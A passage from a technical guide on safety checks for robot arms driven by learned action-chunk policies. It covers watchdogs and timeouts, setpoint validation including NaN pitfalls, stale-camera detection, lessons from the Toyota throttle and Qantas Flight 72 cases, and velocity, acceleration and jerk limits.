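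Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, examined the source code of Toyota's electronic throttle control. The software had 24 tasks, which are separate programs sharing one processor. Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, state that an interrupt routine driven by a hardware timer restarted the watchdog. EDN's *Toyotas killer firmware* explains that this routine would keep running in most task failures, so the watchdog would never reset the controller. An overloaded processor could also misbehave for up to 1.5 s before a reset.

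Barr lists what happened when each of the 24 tasks stopped. The watchdog reset the controller for only one of them. For eight others, another mechanism stalled the engine or cut the throttle, in some cases only after the driver moved a pedal. The remaining 15 failures went undetected in at least one vehicle test.

One of these tasks, known at trial as Task X, calculated the throttle command and contained many of the fail-safes. When it stopped, a separate motor-control task kept applying the last throttle command. In one test with the cruise control set to 68 mph, the car accelerated past 90 mph and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. A robot has the same problem if an interpolator keeps sending setpoints after the policy has stopped.

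Toyota denied that software caused the crash and argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. Barr told the court that Bookout had not, according to *Embedded Expert* (2013). *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013) reported that in a separate federal case that August, Toyota asked the court to exclude Barr's report, calling it an improper attempt to introduce a new theory of the defect. Barr's slides also include quotations from Toyota's side, selected by its opponent. Toyota's expert described the throttle system as having "layers of protection". A Toyota witness accepted that all software has bugs and said that what matters is whether a bug is important.

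NASA engineers had earlier reviewed the software and found no defect they could link to unintended acceleration. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr replies that NASA never ruled out software as a cause.

The verdict does not establish what happened inside the car. Barr conceded that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, and argued that restarting the engine erased the evidence. His criticism of the watchdog is stronger because it rests on the source code and on vehicle tests of task failures. He also proposed that a second processor use signals it already had to reset the main processor if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. This check does not rely on the main processor to report its own failure.

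### When a buffered chunk hides a dead policy

An interpolator on another machine can keep the arm moving for a second after the policy delivers its last chunk. A timer that monitors only the interpolated commands cannot trigger until the queue is empty. By then, a gripper moving at 0.3 m/s has travelled 30 cm without an updated plan.

A timer that monitors the arrival of chunks can trigger much sooner, since the next chunk is due after 0.5 s. The Franka controller receives only the interpolated commands, so this timer has to run beside the interpolator, on a machine that does not depend on the policy computer. A second timer is still needed to monitor the individual commands in case the interpolator fails.

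When the chunk timer triggers, the arm can use the remaining setpoints to slow down along its planned path instead of leaving it. Joint 1 needs 0.34 rad to stop from top speed, as calculated earlier, and setpoints planned at that speed cover this distance in 0.13 s. The timer should therefore trigger no later than 0.87 s after the last chunk arrived, or the joint would pass the end of the planned path before it stopped.

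### Franka's packet-loss rule

Commands reach the Franka arm as network packets, one per millisecond. According to Franka, the arm's controller estimates the contents of a missing packet by assuming constant acceleration for motion commands and constant torque for torque commands. If no packet arrives for 20 cycles (20 ms), the controller stops the control loop with a communication error. A packet can also be missing because the user's program exceeded the time it has for its own calculations, which is about 0.3 ms per cycle.

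At a joint speed of 2.62 rad/s, a tool 0.8 m from the joint's axis travels 42 mm in those 20 ms, before braking starts. If the joint was accelerating at 10 rad/s² when the packets stopped, the extrapolation adds 0.2 rad/s to the joint's speed and about 1.6 mm to the tool's travel.

Braking then takes much longer than detection. At a deceleration of 10 rad/s², the tool travels another 27 cm before it stops. That rate is the limit on commanded motion, and the controller may brake harder, so an integrator should measure the real stopping distance. If 27 cm is roughly right, halving the timeout would save only 2 cm out of about 32 cm, and lowering the arm's speed would reduce the total far more.

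The rule counts only consecutive losses. If 19 packets are missing and the twentieth arrives, the count starts again, so in principle the link could lose 95% of its packets without triggering this error. Franka warns that intermittent losses can still cause discontinuity errors, even when the original commands were within limits. The arm also reports the share of commands that arrive. The program that sends the commands should monitor this figure and request a stop if it falls too low.

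An arm stopped by a communication error can restart without anyone intervening. Franka's library includes a function that clears errors and lets the program continue. A program that calls it automatically after every error turns a latched stop into a brief pause, and the same fault may still be present when the arm resumes.

### Timeouts in other robot interfaces

Universal Robots' open-source client library uses a default timeout of 20 ms for real-time joint commands. The user can change it for each command. If the timeout expires, the control program on the robot ends and the arm stops.

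The open-source framework ros2_control has a separate timeout setting for each type of controller. By default, its differential-drive controller for wheeled bases sets the speed to zero after 0.5 s without a new command. A base moving at 1 m/s travels half a metre in that time. The framework's joint trajectory controller, which accepts a series of arm positions at once, has no active timeout by default. If the user sets one, it starts counting at the end of the trajectory.

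| Interface | Default timeout | Counting starts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka research interface | 20 ms | Last packet | Control loop stops with an error |
| Universal Robots client library | 20 ms | Last command | Control program ends and arm stops |
| ros2_control, differential drive | 500 ms | Last speed command | Speed set to zero |
| ros2_control, joint trajectory | Off | End of trajectory | Arm holds its position |

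The last row matters most for learned policies. If the running example sent each chunk as a trajectory, with a timeout of 0.2 s, the controller would report that the policy had stopped 1.2 s after the last chunk arrived. A separate chunk timer is therefore necessary with this controller too. Defaults can change between software versions, so an assessor should check the values in the installed system.

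None of these timeouts replaces the ones that safety protocols apply to their own messages, which protect the stop signal and not the setpoints.

### Choosing a timeout

A timeout that is too long lets the arm move too far, while one that is too short causes nuisance stops (stops when nothing hazardous is happening), which tempt operators to disable the check.

The upper limit follows from the distance the robot may travel after the last good message. With speed *v*, timeout *T*, reaction time *t*_r and deceleration *a*, that distance is

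*d* = *v*(*T* + *t*_r) + *v*²/(2*a*)

Suppose the gripper moves at 0.3 m/s, brakes at 6 m/s² and may travel 5 cm after its last valid command. Braking takes up 7.5 mm of that distance, so with a reaction time of 10 ms, the timeout for individual commands can be at most about 130 ms. The chunk timer has a different limit because the arm is still following a valid plan while the timer runs. In the running example that limit is 0.87 s, or less if the designer needs a more recent view of the scene.

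The lower limit comes from measuring the time between chunks. The receiver should record this on its own clock, so that a clock correction on the policy computer doesn't look like a delay. The test should include everything that will run in production, such as logging and all the cameras. Huang and colleagues split the delay in their system into image acquisition, inference and post-processing, and analyse the worst case for inference. Measuring each stage separately shows which one causes the longest delays.

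The average interval between chunks, or even the 99th percentile, is a poor basis for the timeout. At two chunks a second, a robot receives 57,600 chunks in an eight-hour shift. If 1% of them arrive after the timeout, the robot makes 576 nuisance stops per shift. To limit this to one stop per shift, the timeout must be long enough that at most one interval in 57,600 exceeds it.

Demonstrating this takes a long test. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The designer would therefore need to run 172,800 chunks, or 24 hours, without a late one. Delays are often not independent, because a hot GPU or a background process can slow many inferences in a row, so several days of testing under different conditions are better evidence than one long, quiet run.

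Suppose the longest interval in such a test is 0.58 s. A chunk timeout of 0.65 s would then leave some margin and still be well below 0.87 s. At 0.3 m/s, the gripper would travel about 20 cm between the last chunk and the start of braking, compared with 15 cm between chunks in normal operation.

Packet losses tend to come in bursts, because one stalled process or overloaded network switch blocks every packet until it recovers. The usual mistake is to calculate the risk of a long run of losses from the average loss rate, as if each loss were independent. If each packet had an independent 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing any given 20 in a row would be 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, and a Franka arm receiving 1,000 packets a second would practically never stop for this reason.

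In a simple model of burst losses, each lost packet is followed by another lost packet with probability *q*. The average burst is then 1/(1 − *q*) packets long, and the chance that a burst reaches 20 packets is *q*¹⁹. In the table, the overall loss stays at 1% and only the average burst length changes.

| Average burst (packets) | Bursts per second | Chance of reaching 20 | Average time between stops |
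|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (independent) | 9.9 | 10⁻³⁸ | 10³⁷ s |
| 2 | 5 | 0.0002% | 29 hours |
| 5 | 2 | 1.4% | 35 seconds |
| 10 | 1 | 13.5% | 7 seconds |

An arm can stop repeatedly even when the packet loss rate is very low. If the sending program freezes for 25 ms once an hour, it loses only 25 of 3.6 million packets, or less than 0.001%, but the arm stops each time.

Designers should therefore record the length of every run of missing packets and set the timeout above the longest run they expect in normal operation. If that timeout is longer than the stopping distance allows, they must shorten the runs or slow the robot. Under Franka's 20 ms rule, only shortening the runs prevents nuisance stops. Moving the interpolator to a dedicated computer with a real-time operating system and a direct network connection can remove many causes of long runs.

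A timeout also misses a policy that is always slightly late. The small arm described earlier ran at about 19 Hz instead of 30 Hz, so each step took about 53 ms instead of 33 ms, and a 100 ms timeout would never have triggered. In the running example, a policy that delivers a chunk every 0.6 s also passes the 0.65 s timer, although the arm is acting on older images than the designer intended. A second check, on the average interval between chunks, can detect this. If the last 20 chunks arrived more than 0.55 s apart on average, the motion controller could slow the arm, then stop it if the delay continues.

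## Rejecting malformed, out-of-range and frozen setpoints

A chunk can arrive on time and still contain unusable numbers or be based on a scene that has since changed. Six checks on its contents can catch many of these faults, and their order matters because each relies on the earlier ones. For example, the receiver has to confirm that the numbers are in radians before it can usefully check their range.

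| Order | Check | Test in the running example | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shape and type | 50 setpoints of seven 32-bit numbers | Six values for seven joints |
| 2 | Units and reference frame | Radians, joint order and frame match the configuration | Degrees in place of radians |
| 3 | Finite values | No infinity and no "not a number" code | Result of dividing zero by zero |
| 4 | Range | Every joint within its position limits | Target beyond the end of a joint's travel |
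| 5 | Agreement | Setpoint close to the measured position | Joints 1 and 3 swapped |
| 6 | Freshness | New chunk number and a recent image | Frozen camera |

UniLabSim uses a similar order. Its safety layer first rejects actions that have the wrong type, the wrong shape or non-finite values. It then limits each joint's range, and then the change between steps. Its list leaves out checks on units, reference frames and agreement with the measured position, so a designer has to add those.

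### Shape, units and reference frame

A chunk in the running example holds 50 × 7 = 350 four-byte numbers, which take up 1,400 bytes. By checking the length, the receiver can reject a chunk with six values per setpoint or eight-byte numbers before it reads any values.

The length check misses a chunk whose rows and columns are swapped, because it still has 350 numbers. The receiver would read seven successive positions of joint 1 as one setpoint for the whole arm. On the Franka arm, the range check catches this. Joint 4 accepts only values below −0.117 rad and joint 6 only values above 0.440 rad, so the swapped setpoint would pass only if joint 1 had moved more than 0.5 rad in two steps. It can move only about 0.1 rad in that time.

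The range check on joint 4 also catches setpoints sent in degrees instead of radians. The joint's permitted positions run from −176.3° to −6.7°, and if the controller reads those numbers as radians, they are all below the lower limit of −3.077 rad. An arm whose joint ranges all include zero lacks this protection, because a command of 2° could be accepted as 2 rad, which is 115°.

It is safer for the policy computer and the motion controller to load the same configuration file, which states the units, joint order, reference frame and limits. Each chunk then carries the file's version number, and the motion controller rejects any chunk with a different version number. UniLabSim likewise recommends that hardware controllers read a generated configuration, because people make mistakes when they copy joint ranges by hand.

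A reference frame is the origin and axes used to measure a position. Frames matter most when a policy outputs movements of the tool instead of joint positions. Suppose the gripper points down and the policy outputs "1 cm forward" along the gripper's own axis. If the controller uses the robot base's forward axis, the gripper moves 1 cm horizontally instead of down. The controller can detect this error only by checking the declared frame, because the movement is finite, small and within range, and so passes all the later checks.

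### How NaN passes a range check

NaN ("not a number") is the floating-point code for an undefined result, such as zero divided by zero. Software bugs are the main concern, since hardware faults rarely produce NaN. Almost any arithmetic with NaN gives NaN, so one bad value can spread through a whole chunk.

A smoothing filter can make a NaN permanent, because it averages each new value with its own previous output. UniLabSim's configuration for the Unitree G1 gives the new value a weight of 1.0, which switches smoothing off for ordinary numbers. A NaN would still persist in the usual formula, because the filter multiplies its old output by zero, and zero times NaN is NaN. The finite-value check must therefore run before any filter.

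Every less-than, greater-than or equals comparison with NaN is false. This defeats the obvious range test:

```c
if (q > q_max || q < q_min) reject();        /* NaN passes */
```

If `q` is NaN, both comparisons are false and the program accepts the setpoint. The correct form defines what is acceptable and rejects everything else:

```c
if (!(q >= q_min && q <= q_max)) reject();   /* NaN fails */
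```

This form also rejects every setpoint if a limit is itself NaN, perhaps because the configuration failed to load, whereas the first form could accept them all.

Clamping, which moves an out-of-range value to the nearest limit, can hide a NaN completely. C programmers often write a clamp with two standard functions:

```c
q = fmax(q_min, fmin(q, q_max));
```

According to The Open Group's POSIX reference page *fmin, fminf, fminl*, `fmin` treats NaN as missing data and returns the other argument. Applying `fmin` to a NaN setpoint for joint 1 therefore gives 2.9007 rad, the joint's upper limit, and later checks receive an ordinary number. If the program applies `fmax` first, the NaN becomes the lower limit instead. The GNU C Library's *Miscellaneous FP arithmetic functions* (2024) describes an alternative, `fminimum`, which returns NaN if either argument is NaN.

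Compiler settings can remove a correct test. The option `-ffinite-math-only`, which is part of the popular `-ffast-math`, lets a compiler assume that NaN and infinity never occur. *Should isnan be optimized out in fast-math mode?*, a discussion among LLVM compiler developers, explains that GCC then replaces `isnan`, the standard test for NaN, with "false". A reply on the GCC mailing list (2009) adds that the compiler also removes comparisons such as `x != x`, another common test. The compiler may also replace the correct range test above with the careless one, because the two are equivalent for ordinary numbers.

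The LLVM developers disagreed about whether a compiler should do this. One argued that anyone who selects the option has promised that the program contains no NaN, which makes a check pointless. Another described a real-time program that needed the extra speed but used NaN to mark array elements it should skip. One suggestion was to enable the option only in release builds, so that checks work during debugging. This would not suit a robot, which needs the check to work in production.

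The option is off by default, as GCC's *Problems with -ffast-math and isnan* notes, but `-Ofast` switches it on. Designers should compile the checking code without it. If that is impossible, the program can examine the number's bits as an integer. A 64-bit floating-point number is infinite or NaN exactly when its 11 exponent bits are all 1.

UniLabSim recommends injecting a NaN action and confirming that the safety layer rejects it. The test should use the same compiled program that will control the robot, since a debug build may have different settings.

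A driverless race car crashed on 29 October 2020 (AI Incident Database, *Autonomous Roborace Car Drove Directly into a Wall*) after an invalid steering command went unchecked. According to a team engineer's Reddit post, quoted in *Here’s Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020), the steering command had become NaN on an earlier lap with a human driver, and the steering then locked fully to the right. When the car received permission to drive itself, it accelerated normally and hit the wall.

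The NaN appeared on the team's monitors among about 1,500 other values, but the operators normally looked only at the indicator flags, which were all green. The software validated only values that were numbers. The engineer's comments don't explain how a NaN became a full-lock command, although a clamp like the one above would have that effect. They are also one team member's account, not the result of an independent investigation.

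### Clamping or rejecting out-of-range values

UniLabSim clamps an out-of-range target, whereas the controller in the running example rejects it. Clamping is reasonable if rounding has pushed a target slightly past a limit. With larger errors, it produces a valid but wrong command. If a bug sends joint 1 a target of 90, in degrees instead of radians, clamping changes it to 2.9007 rad and the joint moves toward 166°. A designer could clamp targets that exceed a limit by up to 0.01 rad, count how often this happens, and reject any that exceed it by more.

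Silent corrections can also make a policy worse at its task. In *ActFovea*'s simulations, a fixed rule that clipped and smoothed actions reduced the success rate from 93.0% to 82.2% when nothing was wrong. That rule also altered ordinary motion, so a clamp that acts only at the joint limits should reduce the success rate less.

### Agreement with the measured position

A setpoint can be within range and still be far from the arm's current position. The motion controller can detect this by comparing each setpoint with the measured joint positions when it is due. For example, the range check misses a swap of the setpoints for joints 1 and 3, but if joint 1 is at 0.2 rad and joint 3 is at −0.4 rad, the swap puts each setpoint about 0.6 rad from where it should be. If the two joints are at similar angles, the swap goes undetected until they move apart.

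This check is especially useful before a motion starts, since someone may have pushed the arm by hand while the policy was stopped. During motion, the gap also grows if an obstacle blocks the arm.

The tolerance must allow for normal lag. If the arm follows its commands 20 ms late, a joint moving at 2.62 rad/s trails its setpoint by about 0.05 rad. A fixed tolerance of 0.1 rad covers this but is loose at low speed. Suppose a bug causes each new chunk to play from the beginning instead of skipping the five setpoints that expired during inference. At the changeover, the setpoint is 100 ms behind the plan, so it is 80 ms behind the arm. The fixed tolerance catches this only if the joint is moving faster than 1.25 rad/s. A tolerance of 0.02 rad plus 0.03 s times the joint speed catches it above 0.4 rad/s.

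Some tasks need a deliberate gap between the commanded and actual positions. To press a part into place, a policy may command a position slightly beyond the surface. With the spring-like controller described earlier, set to a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, a 1 cm gap produces 20 N of force. The designer has to base the tolerance on the force the task needs, or the check will cause a nuisance stop at every insertion.

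### A pause, a hung program and a frozen camera

Setpoints that don't change can be correct. If a person reaches onto the table, a well-trained policy may hold the arm still until the hand is gone. But a hung program can produce the same output if its sending thread keeps repeating the last chunk. With the frozen camera described earlier, the policy still produces new chunks, which may repeat or change.

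A check that rejects repeated values would therefore stop a policy that is rightly waiting, and could miss a frozen camera. Two fields in each chunk distinguish these cases. The sequence number increases by one each time the inference loop completes a chunk, and the capture time records when the camera took the image that the policy used.

| Case | Setpoint values | Sequence number | Capture time | Response |
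|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy holding still | Constant | Advances | Advances | None |
| Program hung, old chunk repeated | Repeating | Stuck | Stuck | Chunk timer triggers a stop |
| New chunks from a frozen camera | Constant or changing | Advances | Stuck | Controlled stop |

The software must copy the capture time unchanged from the image to the chunk, and the interpolator must keep it with each setpoint. If the sending thread attaches the current time instead, a frozen camera appears to be working. If that thread also increments the sequence number, a hung policy appears to be working too. With several cameras, the chunk should carry the oldest capture time, because one working camera could otherwise hide a frozen one.

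The age limit has to exceed the normal delay. If the camera in the running example takes 30 images a second, the latest image is up to 33 ms old when inference begins and 100 to 133 ms old when the chunk arrives, ignoring camera and network delays. A limit of 200 ms leaves some margin. If the camera freezes, one more chunk may arrive just within the limit, and the next arrives 0.5 s later. Detection can therefore take 0.7 s from the last real image, and a gripper moving at 0.3 m/s covers 21 cm in that time. The policy computer can detect the freeze sooner by also checking for missing images between inferences.

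Calculating an age also requires clocks that agree. If the camera's clock is 0.3 s ahead of the motion controller's, an image that is 0.4 s old appears to be only 0.1 s old. One solution is for the motion controller to trigger the camera and number each trigger. The policy computer returns that number with the chunk, and the motion controller looks up when it sent that trigger, according to its own clock.

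### Freshness checks in PaCo-VLA and ActFovea

*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) puts a gate between a vision-language-action model and a robot arm. The model proposes the arm's stiffness and damping during contact, and separate software running at 250 Hz sets the values actually applied. The gate accepts a proposal only if it is finite, fresh and consistent with the current task. Otherwise, the software makes the arm softer and more damped and pauses the task until valid information returns.

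By default, a proposal becomes stale after 0.30 s and a force reading after 0.05 s. The cameras run at 10 Hz and the model makes proposals at 50 Hz, so about five proposals in a row can depend on the same image. Because a proposal's age doesn't reliably indicate the age of its image, a designer who copies these limits should also check the image's capture time.

The finiteness test protects the later steps. One of them adds damping if a stability margin is too small, but a NaN would make that comparison false, so the damping would not be added. The mathematical guarantee in *PaCo-VLA* also assumes finite inputs, so it depends on this test.

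Cao and colleagues tested the correction step with 1,000 deliberately bad proposals. After correction, none violated the stability margin, whereas 50.5% did without it. In a separate simulation, the robot failed its task in all 144 trials when given stale context, although about 142 trials stayed within the force, torque and stability limits. With live images and instructions, it succeeded in 141 of 144. Limiting forces made the stale policy's actions gentler but not correct. The paper does not report separately how many NaN or stale proposals the gate rejected, so its detection rate cannot be determined from these results.

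Even a correctly copied capture time can be wrong if the camera driver puts a new time on an old image, so *ActFovea* also examines the image. It uses the joint readings and recent actions to predict where the gripper should appear and how that part of the image should change. If the joints have moved but the image has not changed, the image is probably stale. During a deliberate pause, the monitor predicts no movement, so an unchanged image is not suspicious. It combines this evidence with capture times and the similarity between successive images. Strong evidence of a frozen image, or a long enough run of stale ones, triggers a hold that only fresh images can release.

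The tests used π0, a vision-language-action policy, on 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 50 attempts at each. Both cameras froze during each attempt and stayed frozen until the end. Without protection, the policy completed the task in 3.05% of the 2,000 attempts. With *ActFovea*, all 2,000 ended in what the paper calls a timely safe failure, meaning that the arm stopped within set limits on time and motion. The arm executed an average of 2.0 actions after detection, compared with 259.2 when the hold was disabled. These counts exclude any motion between the freeze and its detection.

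The paper also tested a simpler rule that held the arm whenever images were too old or repeated. In the frozen-camera test, this rule held the arm in 96.55% of the policy queries, but the paper classed every attempt as unprotected because the rule never ended in a final stop. This label seems too harsh for a fixed arm that can safely stand still.

The simple rule failed more seriously in a second test, in which both cameras ran three frames late. It held the arm almost continuously and no attempt succeeded, while the unprotected policy succeeded in 76.2% of attempts and *ActFovea* in 86.0%. An age limit below the system's normal delay keeps the robot from doing its task, so designers should measure that delay before they set the limit.

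All of these results come from simulation. Comparing images with motion also fails to detect a camera that freezes while the arm is waiting, because neither the joints nor the image changes. A person could then reach in without the policy reacting. Checking whether the capture time is still advancing detects this fault, so a robot needs both methods.

### Qantas Flight 72 and the end of a hold

After rejecting a bad value, a controller has to decide when to trust the source again. On 7 October 2008, a flaw in an algorithm that made this decision injured at least 119 people on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes the algorithm in detail.

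The flight control computers used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, to prevent a stall. They received three measurements of it, compared them 25 times a second and normally used the average of the first two. They limited how fast this average could change, to keep out sudden jumps. If either of the two measurements differed too much from the median of all three, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 s. If a measurement stayed wrong for more than 1 s, they rejected its source for the rest of the flight.

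The flaw was that when the 1.2 s ended, the computers used the current average for one sample without comparing the measurements to detect spikes or limiting the rate of change. If a second spike was present at that moment, they accepted it. The 1 s rule did not help because each spike lasted less than 1 s.

One of the three data units began sending brief false values marked as valid. Two minutes later, two spikes were spaced so that the computers used the false data. In Airbus's reconstruction, the first measurement jumped to 50.6° while the second stayed at 2.3°, giving an average of about 26°. In response, the computers moved the elevators 10° to push the nose down. Their rate limit then prolonged the error by slowing the return to the correct value after the spike ended. The nose-down command lasted almost 2 s and threw nearly everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. Twelve people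 were seriously injured, according to the ATSB.

The computers' self-monitoring detected a discrepancy, and another computer took control. That computer used the same algorithm, so further spikes caused a second, smaller pitch-down less than three minutes after the first.

The computers also applied a 30° range limit to the average angle instead of to each raw measurement. The false measurement was far above 30°, so checking it directly would have disabled one of the two protections and reduced the elevator movement from 10° to 6°. A robot controller should likewise check each raw value before averaging or smoothing it.

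The ATSB lists several features that, in hindsight, could have prevented the flaw or reduced its effect: range checks and rate limits on each measurement, and a comparison with the aircraft's pitch. It also warns that extra checks add complexity and can introduce new errors. Airbus had introduced this flaw while correcting a problem from earlier flight tests. The filter handled almost all the other spikes on the flight, and this was the only known accident of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

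A setpoint filter can have the same flaw. Suppose the motion controller in the running example rejects a bad setpoint, holds the arm for 100 ms and then accepts whatever arrives next. A second bad setpoint five intervals after the first would pass, even if the controller had handled every isolated fault correctly in testing. The controller should end a hold only when a new setpoint passes all six checks, including agreement with the measured position.

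It should also count rejections over a period, for example by stopping the arm after three in any 50 setpoints, because a count of consecutive rejections misses intermittent faults, as Franka's packet-loss rule does. To find timing flaws, testers should inject pairs of faults and increase the interval between them one setpoint at a time until it is longer than the hold.

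## Setting velocity, acceleration and jerk limits

A setpoint can pass every check on its contents and still be too far from the previous one for the arm to follow. Limits on velocity, acceleration and jerk catch this fault. High jerk (a rapid change in acceleration) means the force on a joint changes abruptly, which shakes the arm. The policy in the running example sends only positions, so the motion controller has to calculate all three from them.

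### Calculating the three quantities

The Franka controller uses backward differences: it subtracts the previous value from the new one and divides by the time between them. Franka Robotics gives these formulas for the command *q*ₖ at cycle *k*, with Δ*t* = 0.001 s:

- Velocity: *v*ₖ = (*q*ₖ − *q*ₖ₋₁)/Δ*t*
- Acceleration: *a*ₖ = (*v*ₖ − *v*ₖ₋₁)/Δ*t*
- Jerk: *j*ₖ = (*a*ₖ − *a*ₖ₋₁)/Δ*t*

Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives jerk from four successive positions:

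*j*ₖ = (*q*ₖ − 3*q*ₖ₋₁ + 3*q*ₖ₋₂ − *q*ₖ₋₃)/Δ*t*³

If joint 1 is at rest and the next command is a distance *s* away, the velocity is *s*/Δ*t*, the acceleration is *s*/Δ*t*² and the jerk is *s*/Δ*t*³. The table shows the largest single step that stays within each limit, for commands 1 ms apart and for setpoints 20 ms apart.

| Limit for joint 1 | Largest step in 1 ms (rad) | Largest step in 20 ms (rad) |
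|---|---|---|
| Jerk, 5000 rad/s³ | 0.000005 | 0.04 |
| Acceleration, 10 rad/s² | 0.00001 | 0.004 |
| Velocity, 2.62 rad/s | 0.00262 | 0.0524 |

With a 1 ms cycle, the jerk limit is the strictest of the three, so the arm has to start very gradually. The fastest permitted start moves joint 1 just under 5, 20 and 45 microradians from its rest position after one, two and three cycles. A step of 5 microradians moves a tool 0.8 m from the axis by only 4 micrometres.

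When setpoints are 20 ms apart, the acceleration limit is the strictest and a jerk test adds nothing, because two accelerations within ±10 rad/s² differ by at most 20 rad/s², which over 20 ms is a jerk of 1000 rad/s³. It therefore makes sense to test velocity and acceleration on the policy's original setpoints, then all three quantities on the 1 kHz commands. The second test is necessary because differences over 20 ms are averages, which can hide short peaks. A speed change of 0.2 rad/s between setpoints averages 10 rad/s² and passes, but straight-line interpolation makes the whole change in one 1 ms cycle, which is 200 rad/s².

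Calculating velocity, acceleration and jerk from differences between setpoints also requires a history of earlier values. After a stop, the checking code should fill this history from the robot's reported state, not from the old action chunk. Franka's controller rejects a motion whose first position differs too much from the arm's current position.

Joint 1 can move at up to 2.62 rad/s, but its permitted speed falls near the end of its travel. Franka Robotics' *Program Listing for File rate_limiting.h* gives the limit for motion in the positive direction at joint angle *q*, apart from a small tolerance, as the smaller of 2.62 and √(12 × (2.7501 − *q*)) − 0.30. This allows full speed up to about 2.04 rad, but only 1.43 rad/s at 2.5 rad and 0.48 rad/s at 2.7 rad. For planners that accept only fixed limits, Franka Robotics' *Robot and interface specifications* suggests 2 rad/s between −2.31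 and 2.31 rad.

These numbers change between versions. According to Franka Robotics' *CHANGELOG* for the client library, system version 5.9.0 widened the joint ranges to match the datasheet, and the formula above is now stricter than necessary. A program should read the current limits from the robot instead of copying them.

### How rounding and jitter grow

Each difference magnifies small errors in the positions. If every position can be wrong by up to *e*, the worst-case errors are 2*e*/Δ*t* in velocity, 4*e*/Δ*t*² in acceleration and 8*e*/Δ*t*³ in jerk. The factors 2, 4 and 8 apply when successive errors have opposite signs. At 1 ms, rounding has these effects:

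| Stored precision | Largest rounding error (rad) | Velocity error (rad/s) | Acceleration error (rad/s²) | Jerk error (rad/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four decimal places | 0.00005 | 0.1 | 200 | 400,000 |
| Six decimal places | 0.0000005 | 0.001 | 2 | 4,000 |
| 32-bit number between 2 and 4 rad | 0.00000012 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 950 |

At 1 kHz, rounding joint angles to four decimal places can by itself produce accelerations twenty times the limit. The 32-bit numbers in the running example's chunks are precise enough at 20 ms, where rounding to 32 bits adds only about 0.1 rad/s³ of jerk. The interpolator should convert them to 64-bit numbers before it calculates the 1 kHz commands.

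A limit check needs a margin larger than the rounding error of its inputs. Version 0.18.0 of Franka Robotics' client library changed the robot state to 32-bit numbers, and the arm then reported torque discontinuities that had not occurred. Version 0.20.0 went back to 64 bits. The release notes don't explain the false reports, but rounding is a plausible cause. The library's rate limiter keeps only 0.001 Nm/s below the limit of 1000 Nm/s, and above 32 Nm, rounding the previous torque to 32 bits can change the calculated rate by more than that margin.

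Timing jitter has the same effect as rounding if the interpolator reads its clock in each cycle and sends the planned position for that moment. At 0.5 rad/s, a delay of 0.1 ms shifts the position by 0.00005 rad, as much as rounding to four decimal places can. If early and late commands alternate, jitter of 5 microseconds is enough to reach the acceleration limit, and 1.25 microseconds the jerk limit.

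An ordinary operating system cannot meet those figures, so the interpolator should calculate positions from the number of cycles rather than from the clock. Franka's library supports this by passing the user's program the length of the last cycle, which is exactly 1 ms unless packets were lost.

Jitter also matters for the 20 ms setpoints. At 0.5 rad/s, they are 0.01 rad apart. If two of them arrive after intervals of 18 and 22 ms, and the check divides by those intervals, the speed appears to drop from 0.56 to 0.45 rad/s. That is an apparent deceleration of about 5 rad/s², half the limit, although the planned speed is constant. The check should divide by the scheduled 20 ms, and the timers should detect late setpoints.

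Measured positions are noisier than commanded ones. *Position and velocity feedback low-pass filters*, a guide from the drive maker Synapticon, notes that differentiation amplifies encoder noise and suggests filtering velocity more strongly than position. Acceleration and jerk limits therefore work best on commands. Measured positions are more useful for the agreement check described earlier.

### The seam between two chunks

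In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) illustrate the jump between chunks with an example in which the old chunk goes above an obstacle and the new one goes below it. Either plan would work, but switching between them halfway requires a sudden change of direction. *DiscreteRTC* (2026) likewise attributes jerky motion at chunk boundaries to neighbouring chunks that follow different strategies. According to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), these jumps also occur when the arm pauses during inference, although they are worse when inference overlaps with motion.

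Even a small difference between the old plan and the new chunk can exceed the limits. Suppose joint 1 moves at 0.5 rad/s and the first setpoint of the new chunk is 0.01 rad further ahead than the old plan. If the interpolator spreads this difference evenly over 20 ms, the joint's speed rises by 0.5 rad/s to 1.0 rad/s, which is well below the velocity limit. But with straight-line interpolation, the speed changes in a single 1 ms cycle, so the acceleration is 500 rad/s², 50 times the limit. The jerk is 500,000 rad/s³, 100 times the limit, so the Franka controller aborts the motion.

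The arm needs more time to absorb the difference. If the joint accelerates for half the time and brakes for the other half, correcting a distance *D* takes at least

*T* = 2√(*D*/*a*)

For 0.01 rad at 10 rad/s², this is 63 ms, or slightly more than three setpoint intervals.

A smoother interpolation curve doesn't remove this minimum. A cubic curve that starts and ends the correction at zero speed has a peak acceleration of 6*D*/*T*², which is 150 rad/s² for a 20 ms correction. Spreading the correction over 80 ms reduces the peak to 9.4 rad/s². All these figures assume that the plan itself is not accelerating during the correction.

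Blending works only when the two chunks are versions of the same plan. Black and colleagues warn that averaging can produce poor actions. In their example, averaging a path above an obstacle with one below it could lead straight into the obstacle. The motion controller therefore needs to reject a new chunk when the seam exceeds a threshold. If a correction may take 0.1 s and use half the joint's acceleration, the formula gives a threshold of 0.0125 rad, or 1 cm at the tool. As with timeouts, the designer should record the seams in normal operation before setting the threshold, because a policy that often exceeds it would keep running out of valid chunks.

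### Jerk-limited trajectories with Ruckig

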